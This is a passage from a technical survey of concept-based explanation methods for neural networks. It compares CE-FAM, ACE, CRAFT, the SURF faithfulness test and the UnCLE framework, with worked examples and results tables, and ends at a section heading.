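A concept can therefore draw on many channels, and a channel can contribute to many concepts. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared this method with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, which match CLIP's names to single channels. They scored each heatmap against an outlined region, with 0 being as good as a random region and 1 being perfect, and counted a score above 0.5 as a hit. The table gives the share of hits for an ordinary convolutional network, ResNet50, and for a transformer, ViT-B/16. The outlined regions in the Broden dataset include objects, parts, colours and materials, while those in ImageNet-S are only whole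 objects.

| Method | Broden, ResNet50 | Broden, transformer | ImageNet-S, ResNet50 | ImageNet-S, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 10.5% | 1.3% | 66.2% | 4.5% |
| WWW | 4.8% | 1.7% | 67.4% | 3.8% |
| CE-FAM | 14.9% | 19.3% | 74.4% | 78.3% |

Single channels worked almost as well as combinations for whole objects in ResNet50, but they nearly always failed in the transformer, which is a reason for caution about applying CRP's assumption of one concept per channel to transformers. Part of the gap arises because the single-channel methods leave some concepts without any channel, and each of these counts as a miss. For the Broden concepts that WWW did match in the transformer, its average region score was 0.232, not far below CE-FAM's 0.273. Even CE-FAM missed more than 80% of the Broden regions. In ResNet50, it also did worse than CLIP-Dissect on colours, which single channels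 may represent well.

Transformers also complicate the relevance calculation. The LRP rule above divides relevance according to fixed weights, but attention layers compute their weights from the input, so a relevance method also needs a rule for how much credit the weights themselves get. CE-FAM avoids this by using gradients and treating each block's output as a grid of activations. But Yan and colleagues' tests showed that a transformer's heatmap can peak on the right part while the score depends on something else, so a high hit rate doesn't prove that the score depends on that part.

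CE-FAM's contributions are harder to check than its regions because nobody knows the correct values. Masking a channel also removes everything else it encodes, so part of the measured effect of "fish" may belong to another concept. In one encouraging example, ResNet50 had mistaken an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct class. When Kuroki and Yamasaki covered the yellow areas of the photograph, the network identified the bird correctly. The concept names depend on CLIP and on the user's list of phrases. CLIP tends to capture the most prominent things in a picture and miss the details. Irrelevant concepts add noise if the list is too long, but CE-FAM won't name the watermark unless the list includes it.

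## Whether concepts found in activations account for the output

CE-FAM can only find concepts on the user's list, and CRP works best when each channel represents a single concept. Concept discovery avoids both limits by searching a layer's activations for a few directions that recur across many images. People then name the directions. Even directions that are easy to name may leave out much of what the network computes, so these methods need a test of how well their concepts reproduce the output.

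### From ACE to CRAFT

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, the method mentioned earlier, which clusters segments of a class's photographs by their activations, discards outliers and gives each cluster a TCAV score. The clusters were coherent enough that thirty people could pick out a segment that didn't belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48.

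ACE assigns each segment to one cluster, so a segment can't be partly "saw blade" and partly "vegetation". It also fills the area around the segment with a plain colour, which can itself change the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, avoid both problems in five steps:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut random rectangular crops from them.
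2. Compute each crop's activations at a chosen layer and average them over the positions in the crop.
3. Stack these activations into a table A and find two smaller tables, U and V, with no negative entries, so that A ≈ UVᵀ. Each column of V is a concept vector, and each row of U shows how much of each concept one crop contains.
4. Score how much each concept matters to the class.
5. Draw a heatmap for each concept.

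The third step is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). It allows no negative values, so concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce directions that represent recognisable parts.

In an invented example, a layer has three activations, and the class "chain saw" has two concept vectors, (2, 1, 0) for "saw blade" and (0, 1, 3) for "vegetation". A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) equals 2 × saw blade + 1 × vegetation. If the head computes the chain saw score with weights (3, 1, −1), the score is 12 + 3 − 3 = 12. Each unit of saw blade adds 7 to the score and each unit of vegetation subtracts 2, so the concepts contribute 14 and −2, which also sum to 12.

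For the fourth step, CRAFT multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the head. It repeats this many times and computes the total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all random numbers except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

Here Y is the class score. The index is the share of the variation in Y that would remain, on average, if every concept except i were fixed. In the example, the variances are proportional to 14² = 196 and 2² = 4, so the indices are 0.98 for blade and 0.02 for vegetation. They rank the concepts correctly but don't show that vegetation lowers the score.

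The fifth step needs the gradient of the concept amounts, but there is no simple formula to differentiate because the amounts for a new image come from solving a small optimisation problem. CRAFT obtains the gradient from the conditions that any solution must satisfy. An ordinary attribution method, such as Grad-CAM, can then trace a concept's amount back to the pixels. The resulting heatmaps, like those of Crabbé and van der Schaar, show where the network detects a concept, while the Sobol index measures the concept's importance.

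In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two concepts CRAFT ranked as most influential were dirt, which often appears in pictures of shovels, and ski trousers, which people wear to clear snow. Their heatmaps marked the ground and the astronaut's legs.

If a concept's crops look unrelated, the user can split the concept by taking the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues tested this with 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts, who had to find the odd one out among five crops. Splitting concepts raised the experts' accuracy from 70.2% to 74.8%, which was not statistically significant, and the non-experts' accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0%, which was significant.

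### Whether the explanations help people predict the network

The main human study used three pairs of classes: huskies and wolves, where the network had a known bias; two kinds of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart; and kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. Participants studied images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new images. The table gives their average accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

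| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On huskies and wolves, average accuracy was about 62% without explanations and 94% with CRAFT. Unlike the CRP study, the comparison also measures the value of concepts and locations separately. Concepts alone scored 1.38, the best heatmap alone 1.34, and the two together 1.53.

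On the leaves, the plain gradient did almost as well as CRAFT. On the foxes, people did no better with any method's explanations than with none, and those who saw CRAFT's were right only 52% of the time. Combining concepts with locations therefore helped most when the network relied on one simple cue, such as snow, and did not help people understand its more complicated mistakes.

### Concepts as the inputs of an attribution method

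Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that steps 3 and 4 are both familiar problems. Finding the directions is dictionary learning, the task of rebuilding data from a small set of building blocks. ACE's clustering, NMF, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders all do this under different constraints. On a ResNet-50, PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, followed by NMF at 0.57 and clustering at 0.66. But PCA's directions changed most when the researchers used different subsets of the images.

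Scoring the concepts is feature attribution in which the concept amounts u replace the pixels and the function g(uVᵀ) replaces the whole network. TCAV uses the gradient of this function. Setting one concept to zero corresponds to covering part of an image. Fel, Boutin and colleagues adapted existing attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, to derive seven new concept scores.

Attribution methods have the same faults when applied to concepts. A gradient still describes only small changes. Setting the "saw blade" concept to zero may produce activations that no real photograph would, just as covering part of a photograph with a grey square produces an unnatural image. The head's response may then mean little. The theorems about complete and linear attribution methods would apply to concept scores if the head were flexible enough.

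The choice of method matters less at the last layer, where the head is linear and a concept's contribution is its amount times a fixed weight, as in the chain saw example. Fel, Boutin and colleagues proved that in this case four methods, including Integrated Gradients and removing one concept at a time, rank the concepts perfectly according to three standard tests that add or remove concepts. The plain gradient doesn't always rank them perfectly, because it is 7 for blade however much blade the image contains. Since the gradient is the same for every image, a TCAV score at a linear head can only be 0 or 1.

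These scores also apply to single images, so they can show why a network makes particular mistakes. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and mistook a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

### How much the concepts leave out

Perfect scores for the concepts are of limited use if the concepts can't reproduce the output. Kůr and colleagues relate three kinds of error. An encoder E turns activations into concept values, and a decoder D turns those values back into activations. Running the head on the rebuilt activations gives a second version of the network:

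f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

All three errors are root-mean-square averages over the inputs:

- **Reconstruction error (RE)** is the distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones.
- **Fidelity error (FE)** is the distance between the outputs of f and f_A.
- **Model completeness error (MCE)** is the smallest error that any function could achieve when it predicts f's output from the concept values alone.

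They satisfy

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE

The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and running the head is one of the functions allowed in the definition of MCE, and the best allowed function can't do worse than that one. In the second inequality, L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two sets of activations. If the rebuilt activations are close to the real ones and L is small, the outputs must be close too.

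Suppose a layer has two activations and the head computes 4z₁ + 3z₂, so L = √(4² + 3²) = 5. The only concept records z₁, and the decoder sets z₂ to zero. If z₂ is 0.5 in every image, RE is 0.5 and FE is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is below the bound of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. MCE is zero, because a different head could add 1.5 to every output and match the original output exactly.

Kůr and colleagues tested the inequalities on a ResNet-50 with five discovery methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The bounds always held but were loose. Just before the final layer, FE was about a quarter of L · RE because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affected the head. Training new heads on the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the error probably came from information missing from the concepts. With linear decoders, the predicted class's score was typically off by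 about 6, a large error even though the bounds held.

Like Bahadori and Heckerman's residual, MCE credits a concept with everything its value encodes, including any information the concept's name doesn't describe. A low MCE therefore shows that the concept values are sufficient to account for the output, but not that the information described by their names would be sufficient by itself.

### When concept scores add up

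The concept scores plus a baseline must also add up to the output. Kůr and colleagues prove that they do for f_A if the decoder and head together form a linear function plus a constant. In that case, adding a concept to the baseline, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its value by its gradient all give the same score. Even when the scores add up exactly to the output of f_A, the total still differs from the real network's output by the fidelity error.

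The sums can fail when concepts interact. Suppose the output is

y = c₁ × c₂

and both concepts equal 1, so the output is 1. Removing either concept reduces the output to 0, a loss of 1, so the scores add up to 2. Multiplying value by gradient also gives 1 for each concept. Adding either concept alone to a baseline of zero leaves the output at 0, so those scores add up to 0. Shapley values would give each concept 0.5, which adds up correctly, but a reader who saw only those values couldn't tell that the output needs both concepts.

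Kůr and colleagues also bound the discrepancy for curved functions. In the multiplication example, the bound is 2 and the actual discrepancy is 1. In practice the bound was far too loose to be useful. With a nonlinear decoder on the ResNet-50, it was between about 1,700 and 2,700, while the actual discrepancies never exceeded 4.5. Using more concepts made f_A more faithful, but the scores from adding or removing concepts then added up less well. Even at the last layer, the sums are exact only for class scores, because converting them to probabilities generally makes the function nonlinear.

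### A linear test and random concepts

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that concept discovery methods looked faithful because researchers tested them badly. Some studies deleted concepts and measured the drop in the network's accuracy, but deleting concepts produces unnatural activations. Others rebuilt the output from the concepts with a procedure too complicated for a reader to follow, and ignored the importance scores shown to the reader.

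Their own test, SURF, allows only a weighted sum. For class k, it predicts the score

ŷₖ = Σ αₖᵢ · cₖᵢ(x)

where cₖᵢ(x) is the value of the class's i-th concept in the image and αₖᵢ is the importance the method gave it. SURF then compares the predicted and real scores for every class. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap.

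Kumar and Ahuja checked the test on three explanations of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object. The first, a perfect explanation, used the head's own weights, with one direction and one importance per class. The second kept the directions but used random importances, and the third used random directions and importances. If the test is sound, each should score worse than the one before. The table gives the probability error and, in brackets, the share of images for which the explanation's top class matched the network's.

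| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 (100%) | 0.862 (97.5%) | 0.883 (1.3%) |
| ICE's test | 0.000 (100%) | 0.000 (100%) | 0.882 (3.3%) |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.865 (9.0%) | 0.125 (97.6%) |

ICE, a forerunner of CRAFT, also uses NMF. Its test rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the head on them. The test never uses the importances, so it can't detect that the importances are random. ConceptSHAP's test trains a small extra network to rebuild the activations, and it gave the random explanation a much better score than the perfect one. The perfect concepts contained all the information needed, so their poor score suggests that the extra network trained badly. The more general problem, shown by the good score for random concepts, is that a flexible decoder can get the right answer from meaningless concepts.

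Kumar and Ahuja left the deletion tests out of this comparison. Some of these tests might have passed the second stage, because they delete concepts in order of importance, and random importances would change that order.

Random baselines have exposed similar problems in other concept methods. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) found that bottleneck models built on random directions can classify about as accurately as those built on named concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), linear classifiers detected concepts in autoencoders with parts frozen at random values almost as well as in fully trained ones, with gaps of 0.001 to 0.07. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that one score for judging dictionary units hardly distinguished trained autoencoders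 from untrained ones or from random activations.

### Which methods proved unfaithful

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class.

| Method | Average error in class scores | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
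| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

CDISCO finds its directions with a method related to PCA. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by a set of directions instead of one, so five of their concepts can describe more of the activations. None of the methods reproduced the output well. Even the most faithful, the sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of about 0.2. It also had the smallest errors on two other object classifiers, though on one of them its probability error was 0.567. In estimating a person's age from a photograph, the autoencoder's predictions differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average.

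Kumar and Ahuja give two reasons for the poor results. Most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, but the test also applies those concepts to images of other classes. Most methods also aim to reconstruct the activations rather than the class scores. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can make their sums exact by adding a remainder, but a user can't interpret the remainder.

### Simple sums and hidden work

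A test that uses a complicated decoder can keep the output accurate with only a few readable concepts, but the reader then has to work through the decoder to get from the concepts to the prediction. In the check with one concept per class, the weighted sum took 200 arithmetic operations. ICE's test took 614,000, and ConceptSHAP's took 205 million and had about a million learned parameters. Kumar and Ahuja count this extra computation as a loss of interpretability that earlier evaluations didn't measure.

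The argument is convincing for ConceptSHAP but weaker for ICE. Kůr and colleagues show that ICE's decoder and a linear head combine into one weight per concept. These weights need to be computed only once. In the chain saw example, blade gets a weight of 7 and vegetation a weight of −2. The user then needs only a short sum, however many operations it took to find the weights. Hidden computation is a problem when the decoder or head is nonlinear and the two can't be reduced to one weight per concept.

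Showing more concepts is another way to trade simplicity for faithfulness, but it worked for only some methods. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. CDISCO, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CRAFT improved little or got worse on at least one measure. Kumar and Ahuja suggest adding concepts until the improvement levels off, whereas earlier studies set the number arbitrarily, at 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. With five concepts per class, reproducing all 101 class scores in their test requires the reader to consider 505 concept values, well above Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit of 32.

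### Whether the linear test is fair

A weighted sum is a natural test at the last layer because the head itself computes one. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF doesn't apply to earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear. SURF therefore can't test CRAFT's method of splitting a concept at an earlier layer.

Even at the last layer, the test treats every importance score as a weight, although some scores were not meant to be used that way. Kumar and Ahuja used Sobol indices for CRAFT, according to their supplement. In the chain saw example, the true score is 7 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 12, but the Sobol indices give 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.98. CRAFT would fail even though its directions and ranking are right. For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, the researchers calculated the importances from the head's weights, as a weighted sum requires.

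CRAFT's results partly fit this explanation. Its top class usually matched the network's, but its probability error was close to that of a random explanation. The network's own directions with random importances produced the same pattern. But on the other two object classifiers, CRAFT's top class matched only 51.0% and 8.4% of the time, so the scale of the importances may not be the only problem. Repeating the test with the head's weights given to every method would show how much of the error comes from the directions.

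One argument for SURF is that users see the Sobol indices, not the weights, so they couldn't work out the class score from CRAFT's explanation. But many users instead want to know which concepts matter to a class, or what the network will do with a new image. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations by whether they help an automated simulator predict the network's answers. CRAFT did well on a human version of this task with huskies and wolves, which is evidence that it conveyed something true about that network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs eight ways of measuring faithfulness and argues that the word doesn't specify which relation between model and explanation to measure. SURF is a good test of whether a reader could calculate the output from the explanation, but a poor test of whether a method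 has found the right concepts.

A method can also pass the test without explaining anything. The perfect explanation in the check used a single direction for each class, taken from the head's weights. It would attribute the label "chain saw" to a large amount of the chain saw direction in the image. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a separate assessment of whether people can understand the concepts.

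## UnCLE, which runs LIME, SHAP and Anchors on concepts

Concept discovery needs a network's activations, but companies often let outsiders see only the outputs of their commercial models. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only outputs, though they score words and image patches instead of concepts. UnCLE, a framework by Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), runs such methods on concepts without changing their algorithms.

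### What stays and what changes

To explain one prediction, these methods all take the same four steps:

1. List conditions that the input meets, such as "contains the word 'crude'" or "shows patch 12".
2. Generate altered inputs that meet only some of the conditions.
3. Run the model on each altered input.
4. Fit a simple explanation that predicts the model's answer from the conditions.

UnCLE changes only the first two steps. In step 1, UnCLE uses concepts as the conditions. A language model proposes the concepts for texts, and for photographs they are the objects outlined by SAM (Segment Anything Model), a general segmentation network. In step 2, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes the altered texts, and the image generator Blended Latent Diffusion alters photographs by repainting parts of them.

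The concept list depends on how the researchers ask for it. In ConLUX, an earlier version of the work, they asked GPT-3.5 for perspectives from which to judge a film, then told it to refine its answers until they helped to classify labelled examples correctly. This favours concepts that ought to matter, so the list could omit a director's name even if the model relied on it.

### One film review, by words and by concepts

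One of ConLUX's prompts includes a review whose writer liked "the real issues tucked between the silly and crude storyline". According to the prompt, the review meets four concepts: a captivating plot, believable characters, a confusing narrative and some originality.

Ordinary LIME would blank out random words in this review, run the classifier on about a thousand of the resulting copies, and fit a weight for each word. "Liked" might get a positive weight and "crude" a negative one. Many of the copies would be barely readable, so the classifier's outputs on them may be poor evidence of how it treats real reviews.

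UnCLE would ask for new sentences that resemble the review but meet different combinations of concepts. Suppose, to keep the example small, that only two concepts vary and that the classifier gives these invented probabilities of a positive review:

| Believable characters | Confusing narrative | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| No | No | 0.4 |

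LIME's regression now gives believable characters a score of 0.5 and the confusing narrative −0.2. Kernel SHAP would give the same scores here, because the two effects add without interacting.

The same four samples can also produce other kinds of explanation. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, finds a sufficient condition, meaning a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction. Here "the characters are believable" is enough, since the probability stays above 0.5 whatever the narrative is like. LORE fits a decision tree to the samples, which can also provide a counterfactual, meaning a change that reverses the prediction. For this review, making the characters unbelievable would change the prediction to negative. Liu, Yu and Zhang offer all three forms together as a "unified" explanation.

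### The gains over words and patches

Liu, Yu and Zhang tested UnCLE on film reviews, fake news, three sets of photographs, and yes-or-no questions about pictures. They report an average gain of 56.8% in fidelity, their word for faithfulness, over the feature-level versions. This must be a relative figure, because the absolute gains are much smaller. The table lists the absolute gains in percentage points, along with the results for Qwen2.5-VL, the model that answered the picture questions.

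| Method and measure | Words and patches (Qwen2.5-VL) | Concepts (Qwen2.5-VL) | Average change, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, coverage | 10.5% | 21.8% | +11.2 |
| Anchors, precision | 75.4% | 93.1% | +13.0 |
| LORE, coverage | 8.5% | 21.8% | +9.5 |
| LORE, precision | 64.7% | 73.2% | +10.6 |
| LIME, fall in probability | 24.5% | 40.7% | +16.4 |
| Kernel SHAP, fall in probability | 31.6% | 39.8% | +15.1 |
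| LIME, answer unchanged | 21.2% | 5.1% | −14.8 |
| Kernel SHAP, answer unchanged | 16.9% | 3.0% | −13.8 |

Coverage is the share of samples in which a rule's conditions hold, and precision is how often the rule is right about those samples. The last four rows come from deletion tests. The researchers masked the k% of conditions with the highest scores, for k from 1 to 100, and recorded how far the probability of the original answer fell and how often the answer stayed the same. Larger falls and fewer unchanged answers are better.

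For these comparisons, Liu, Yu and Zhang drew the samples the way the feature-level methods do. That should put UnCLE at a disadvantage, since it fitted its explanations to generated samples. But the deletion tests favor UnCLE, because concepts are usually bigger than patches. If a space shuttle fills 40% of a photograph and LIME divides the picture into 50 equal patches, masking the top 10% of patches removes five of them, at most a quarter of the shuttle. If SAM divides the same picture into ten objects and surfaces, masking the top 10% removes one of them, which can be the whole shuttle. The probability would fall further in the second case even if both rankings were perfect. A fairer test would mask equal areas. In texts, it is unclear how to mask a concept like "confusing narrative", since no particular words express it.

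Size may also explain part of the gain in coverage. If each condition held in half of the samples, independently of the others, a rule with four conditions would cover about 6% of samples and a rule with two would cover 25%. On film reviews, the coverage of Anchors' rules for DeepSeek-V3 rose from 4.7% to 23.5%, as one would expect if the rules only got shorter. But shorter rules are usually less precise, and UnCLE's were more precise. That makes the Anchors result better evidence than the deletion tests, which Kumar and Ahuja regard as a proxy for faithfulness that flawed heatmap methods have passed before.

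### Concepts or better fillings

UnCLE changes both the units and the way it removes them, so the gains could come from either change. Using a generator to remove features helps even without concepts. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainting model, which fills gaps with plausible scenery, to three feature-level methods. All three became more accurate on localisation and deletion measures and less sensitive to their settings. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does the same for LIME with a newer inpainting model. It keeps LIME's patches but fills the removed ones with inpainted content instead of their average colour, and it can extend the filled area beyond a patch's edges.

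Changing how hidden patches are filled in can move a deletion score by more than 15 points. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) ran LIME on 512 photographs with three ways of hiding patches. After LIME's highest-ranked patches were removed, accuracy was 57.0% when LIME had blacked patches out, 34.8% when it had greyed them out, and 22.9% when it had used layer masking, which keeps the hidden area from affecting the network's inner layers. The patches came from Quickshift, as did those for UnCLE's baselines, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Running LIME on ordinary patches filled in by Blended Latent Diffusion would show how much the concepts themselves contribute.

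### Against methods built for concepts

Explain Any Concept (EAC) comes close to the opposite half of that experiment, because it also takes its concepts from SAM but blanks them out. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, compute a Shapley value for each segment. This normally requires running the model on a great many masked images, so they first train a cheap substitute for the one image they want to explain:

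f′(b) = g(h′(b))

b is a list of ones and zeros that records which segments are visible, g is the original model's last layer, and h′ is a small new network trained to produce the inputs to g. The original model processes only enough masked images to train h′, and the substitute then processes the 50,000 samples used to compute the Shapley values. Reusing g should make the substitute more accurate than LIME's linear model, but it also means that EAC, unlike UnCLE, needs access to the last layer.

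ConceptLIME also replaces LIME's patches with concepts. According to *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification*, this only partly solves LIME's problems, some of which come from its random sampling.

Liu, Yu and Zhang compared these methods by how accurately each explanation predicted whether the model would keep its answer on an altered input. For texts, the competing methods were the bottleneck model TBM and LACOAT, which uses concepts found in activations. The table gives the range across models and datasets.

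| Explanation | Texts | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LACOAT | 65.8–75.2% | – |
| TBM | 75.4–82.4% | – |
| ConceptLIME | – | 72.1–84.1% |
| EAC | – | 74.3–84.6% |
| Kernel SHAP with UnCLE | 82.3–87.1% | 83.1–89.4% |
| UnCLE, unified | 87.3–92.6% | 89.1–92.6% |

This time the altered inputs were concept-level samples, which favours UnCLE because it had learned from generated edits, while EAC had learned from images with segments blanked out. Kernel SHAP with UnCLE beat EAC by about 7 points on average, although both assign Shapley values to SAM's segments. Much of that gap may therefore exist because UnCLE's training samples were more like the test samples, and a test on blanked-out images might reverse it. The percentages should also be compared with a baseline, because if the model keeps its answer on 75% of the altered inputs, someone who always predicts "same answer" will be right 75%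 of the time.

### How the samples change the meaning of a score

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, show why the choice of samples matters so much. They start from three requirements for a score that measures a concept's influence on a model. Each example must contribute separately, and the contributions must add up. Splitting an example into two identical ones that share its probability must not change the total. And the contribution must be high when the concept and the prediction agree and low when they don't. The first two requirements force the score into the form

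M = Σ p(x) · s(f(x), c(x))

where f(x) is +1 if the model predicts the class and −1 if it doesn't, c(x) runs from −1 (concept absent) to +1 (present), and p(x) is the probability of drawing the input x. The function s measures agreement, and the simplest choice is f(x) · c(x). The probabilities p are part of the definition, so there is no score for a model and a concept alone.

Suppose a model recognises space shuttles perfectly and ignores launch towers. In a collection of 100 photographs, 50 show a shuttle, and a tower appears in 45 of these and in 5 of the others. The tower and the prediction agree in 90 photographs and disagree in 10, so M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The tower scores this high only because, like the colour of the drawn bars, it accompanies what the model uses. If a generator instead adds or removes shuttles and towers independently, so that each of the four combinations makes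 up a quarter of the samples, agreement and disagreement are equally common and M is 0.

Feng and colleagues also define two one-sided scores. The average of c(x) over the inputs that the model assigns to the class measures how necessary the concept is, and the average of f(x) over the inputs with the concept measures how sufficient it is. For the tower, both scores are 0.8 in the collection and 0 with independent edits. So "necessary" and "sufficient" here describe how often the concept and the model's prediction of the class occur together in the samples, and they have a causal meaning only if the way the samples were generated supports one.

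Feng and colleagues computed their scores on real photographs. For "cat" predictions, tails, torsos and legs scored higher for a random forest and eyes scored higher for a logistic regression, though both classifiers were 87% accurate. Feng and colleagues read this as a difference in what the models rely on, but the photographs each model labels "cat" may just differ in what else is visible. The scores were still useful for finding 13 irrelevant concepts that were too common among CLIP's predictions for ten classes. Subtracting those concepts from the class descriptions raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.680 to 0.704.

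They also prove that an averaged version of TCAV approximates the necessity score at the last layer. But for an error below 0.1, the activations of every image in the class must have a cosine similarity of more than 0.998 with the class's weights, which is unlikely for real classes.

UnCLE's independent edits avoid the tower problem, but they produce combinations that rarely occur. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, warns that unconstrained edits by a language model often drift from natural data, so it uses real examples that differ from the original in a few recorded properties. However, real examples bring the correlations back. On LIBERTy, where changing one concept should also change its effects, Toker and colleagues found that matching to existing texts generally beat generated counterfactuals.

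### What else the generator changes

Independent edits help only if the generator changes nothing else that the model uses. Liu, Yu and Zhang found that, on average, 96.8% of generated inputs met the requested concepts. They checked photographs with an object detector, and texts about named people, places and organisations with a BERT model. For film reviews and fake news, they used GPT-4o both to extract the concepts and to judge whether the new sentences met them.

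None of these checks detects unrequested changes. ConLUX's prompt limits each new text to 20 words, and the review above has 29, so every rewrite has to drop something. A rewrite that lost the phrase "what i liked about it" could still pass the check for believable characters, and the effect of the missing "liked" on the classifier would then count towards a concept. In the prompt, the "silly and crude storyline" also counts as evidence of both a confusing narrative and limited originality, so a generator can hardly remove one and leave the other without rewriting that phrase.

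Photographs are safer in this respect, because Blended Latent Diffusion confines most of its changes to a chosen region. But it has to fill that region with something. If it replaces a shuttle with an aeroplane, the shuttle's score partly measures the effect of the aeroplane, and the image would still pass a check that only detects shuttles.

Liu, Yu and Zhang tried other generators and found that most met the requests about as often. The smallest, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, met them 91.3% to 92.4% of the time. The explanations could still differ between generators, because two generators can both follow instructions but make different incidental changes. A simple control would be to ask for rewrites that keep every concept and measure how much the explained model's output still changes.

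### People and running time

Eighteen graduate students with machine learning experience saw photographs with explanations, then predicted how the model would label versions with altered concepts. Students given a sufficient condition from Anchors were right 72.0% of the time when they predicted that the label would stay the same, compared with 63.9% for those given EAC's scores. When students predicted that the label would change, those given LORE's counterfactuals were right 97.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for those given EAC's scores. Students also made these predictions slightly more often with UnCLE's explanations.

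Both groups of explanations used concepts, so the study tests the form of the explanation. A typical rule was that if the highlighted area remained, the model would still predict "space shuttle", which closely matches the question the students had to answer. With EAC, they had to work out the answer from positive and negative scores. The researchers also kept only students who followed a deliberately counter-intuitive explanation in a trial. That is a sensible way to test what an explanation conveys, but ordinary users may trust their own expectations instead.

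UnCLE is slower than the methods it extends because every altered input requires a call to a generator. ConLUX used 1,000 samples for most LIME and Kernel SHAP explanations. When Liu, Yu and Zhang gave several methods the same running time, UnCLE did worse than the others with very little time and better with more.

### Losing the exact location

A concept score for a text doesn't show which words affected the classifier. The reader learns that a confusing narrative lowered the rating by 0.2, but not whether the classifier reacted to "silly", to "crude" or to something the concept doesn't cover. Explanations of photographs keep some information about location, since SAM's segments have outlines, which the students saw highlighted. However, a sepia tint has no outline, and an outline shows only which object mattered. If SAM outlines a whole cormorant, UnCLE can report that the bird was essential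 to the answer "cormorant", which is faithful but nearly useless because it doesn't show whether the network used the hooked bill or the dark back.

*CAVLI* keeps both kinds of information by comparing two maps of the same image, one showing the regions associated with a concept and the other showing the regions that matter to the decision. It takes a large overlap as a sign that the decision depends on the concept. Overlap is weaker evidence than an edit, because two properties can share a region, as colour and orientation do in the drawn bars. UnCLE could recover some of the lost detail by running ordinary LIME on the words or patches inside its highest-scoring concepts, but only when those concepts have a location.

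## Minimal sets of concepts that keep or change a prediction

The rules that UnCLE takes from Anchors hold only for most of the samples it generates. Formal explanation methods prove that a rule holds for every allowed input. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) studies two kinds of formal explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features for which changing only those features can change the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it would also work, so one prediction can have many minimal sets of different sizes.

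### Proofs about pixels

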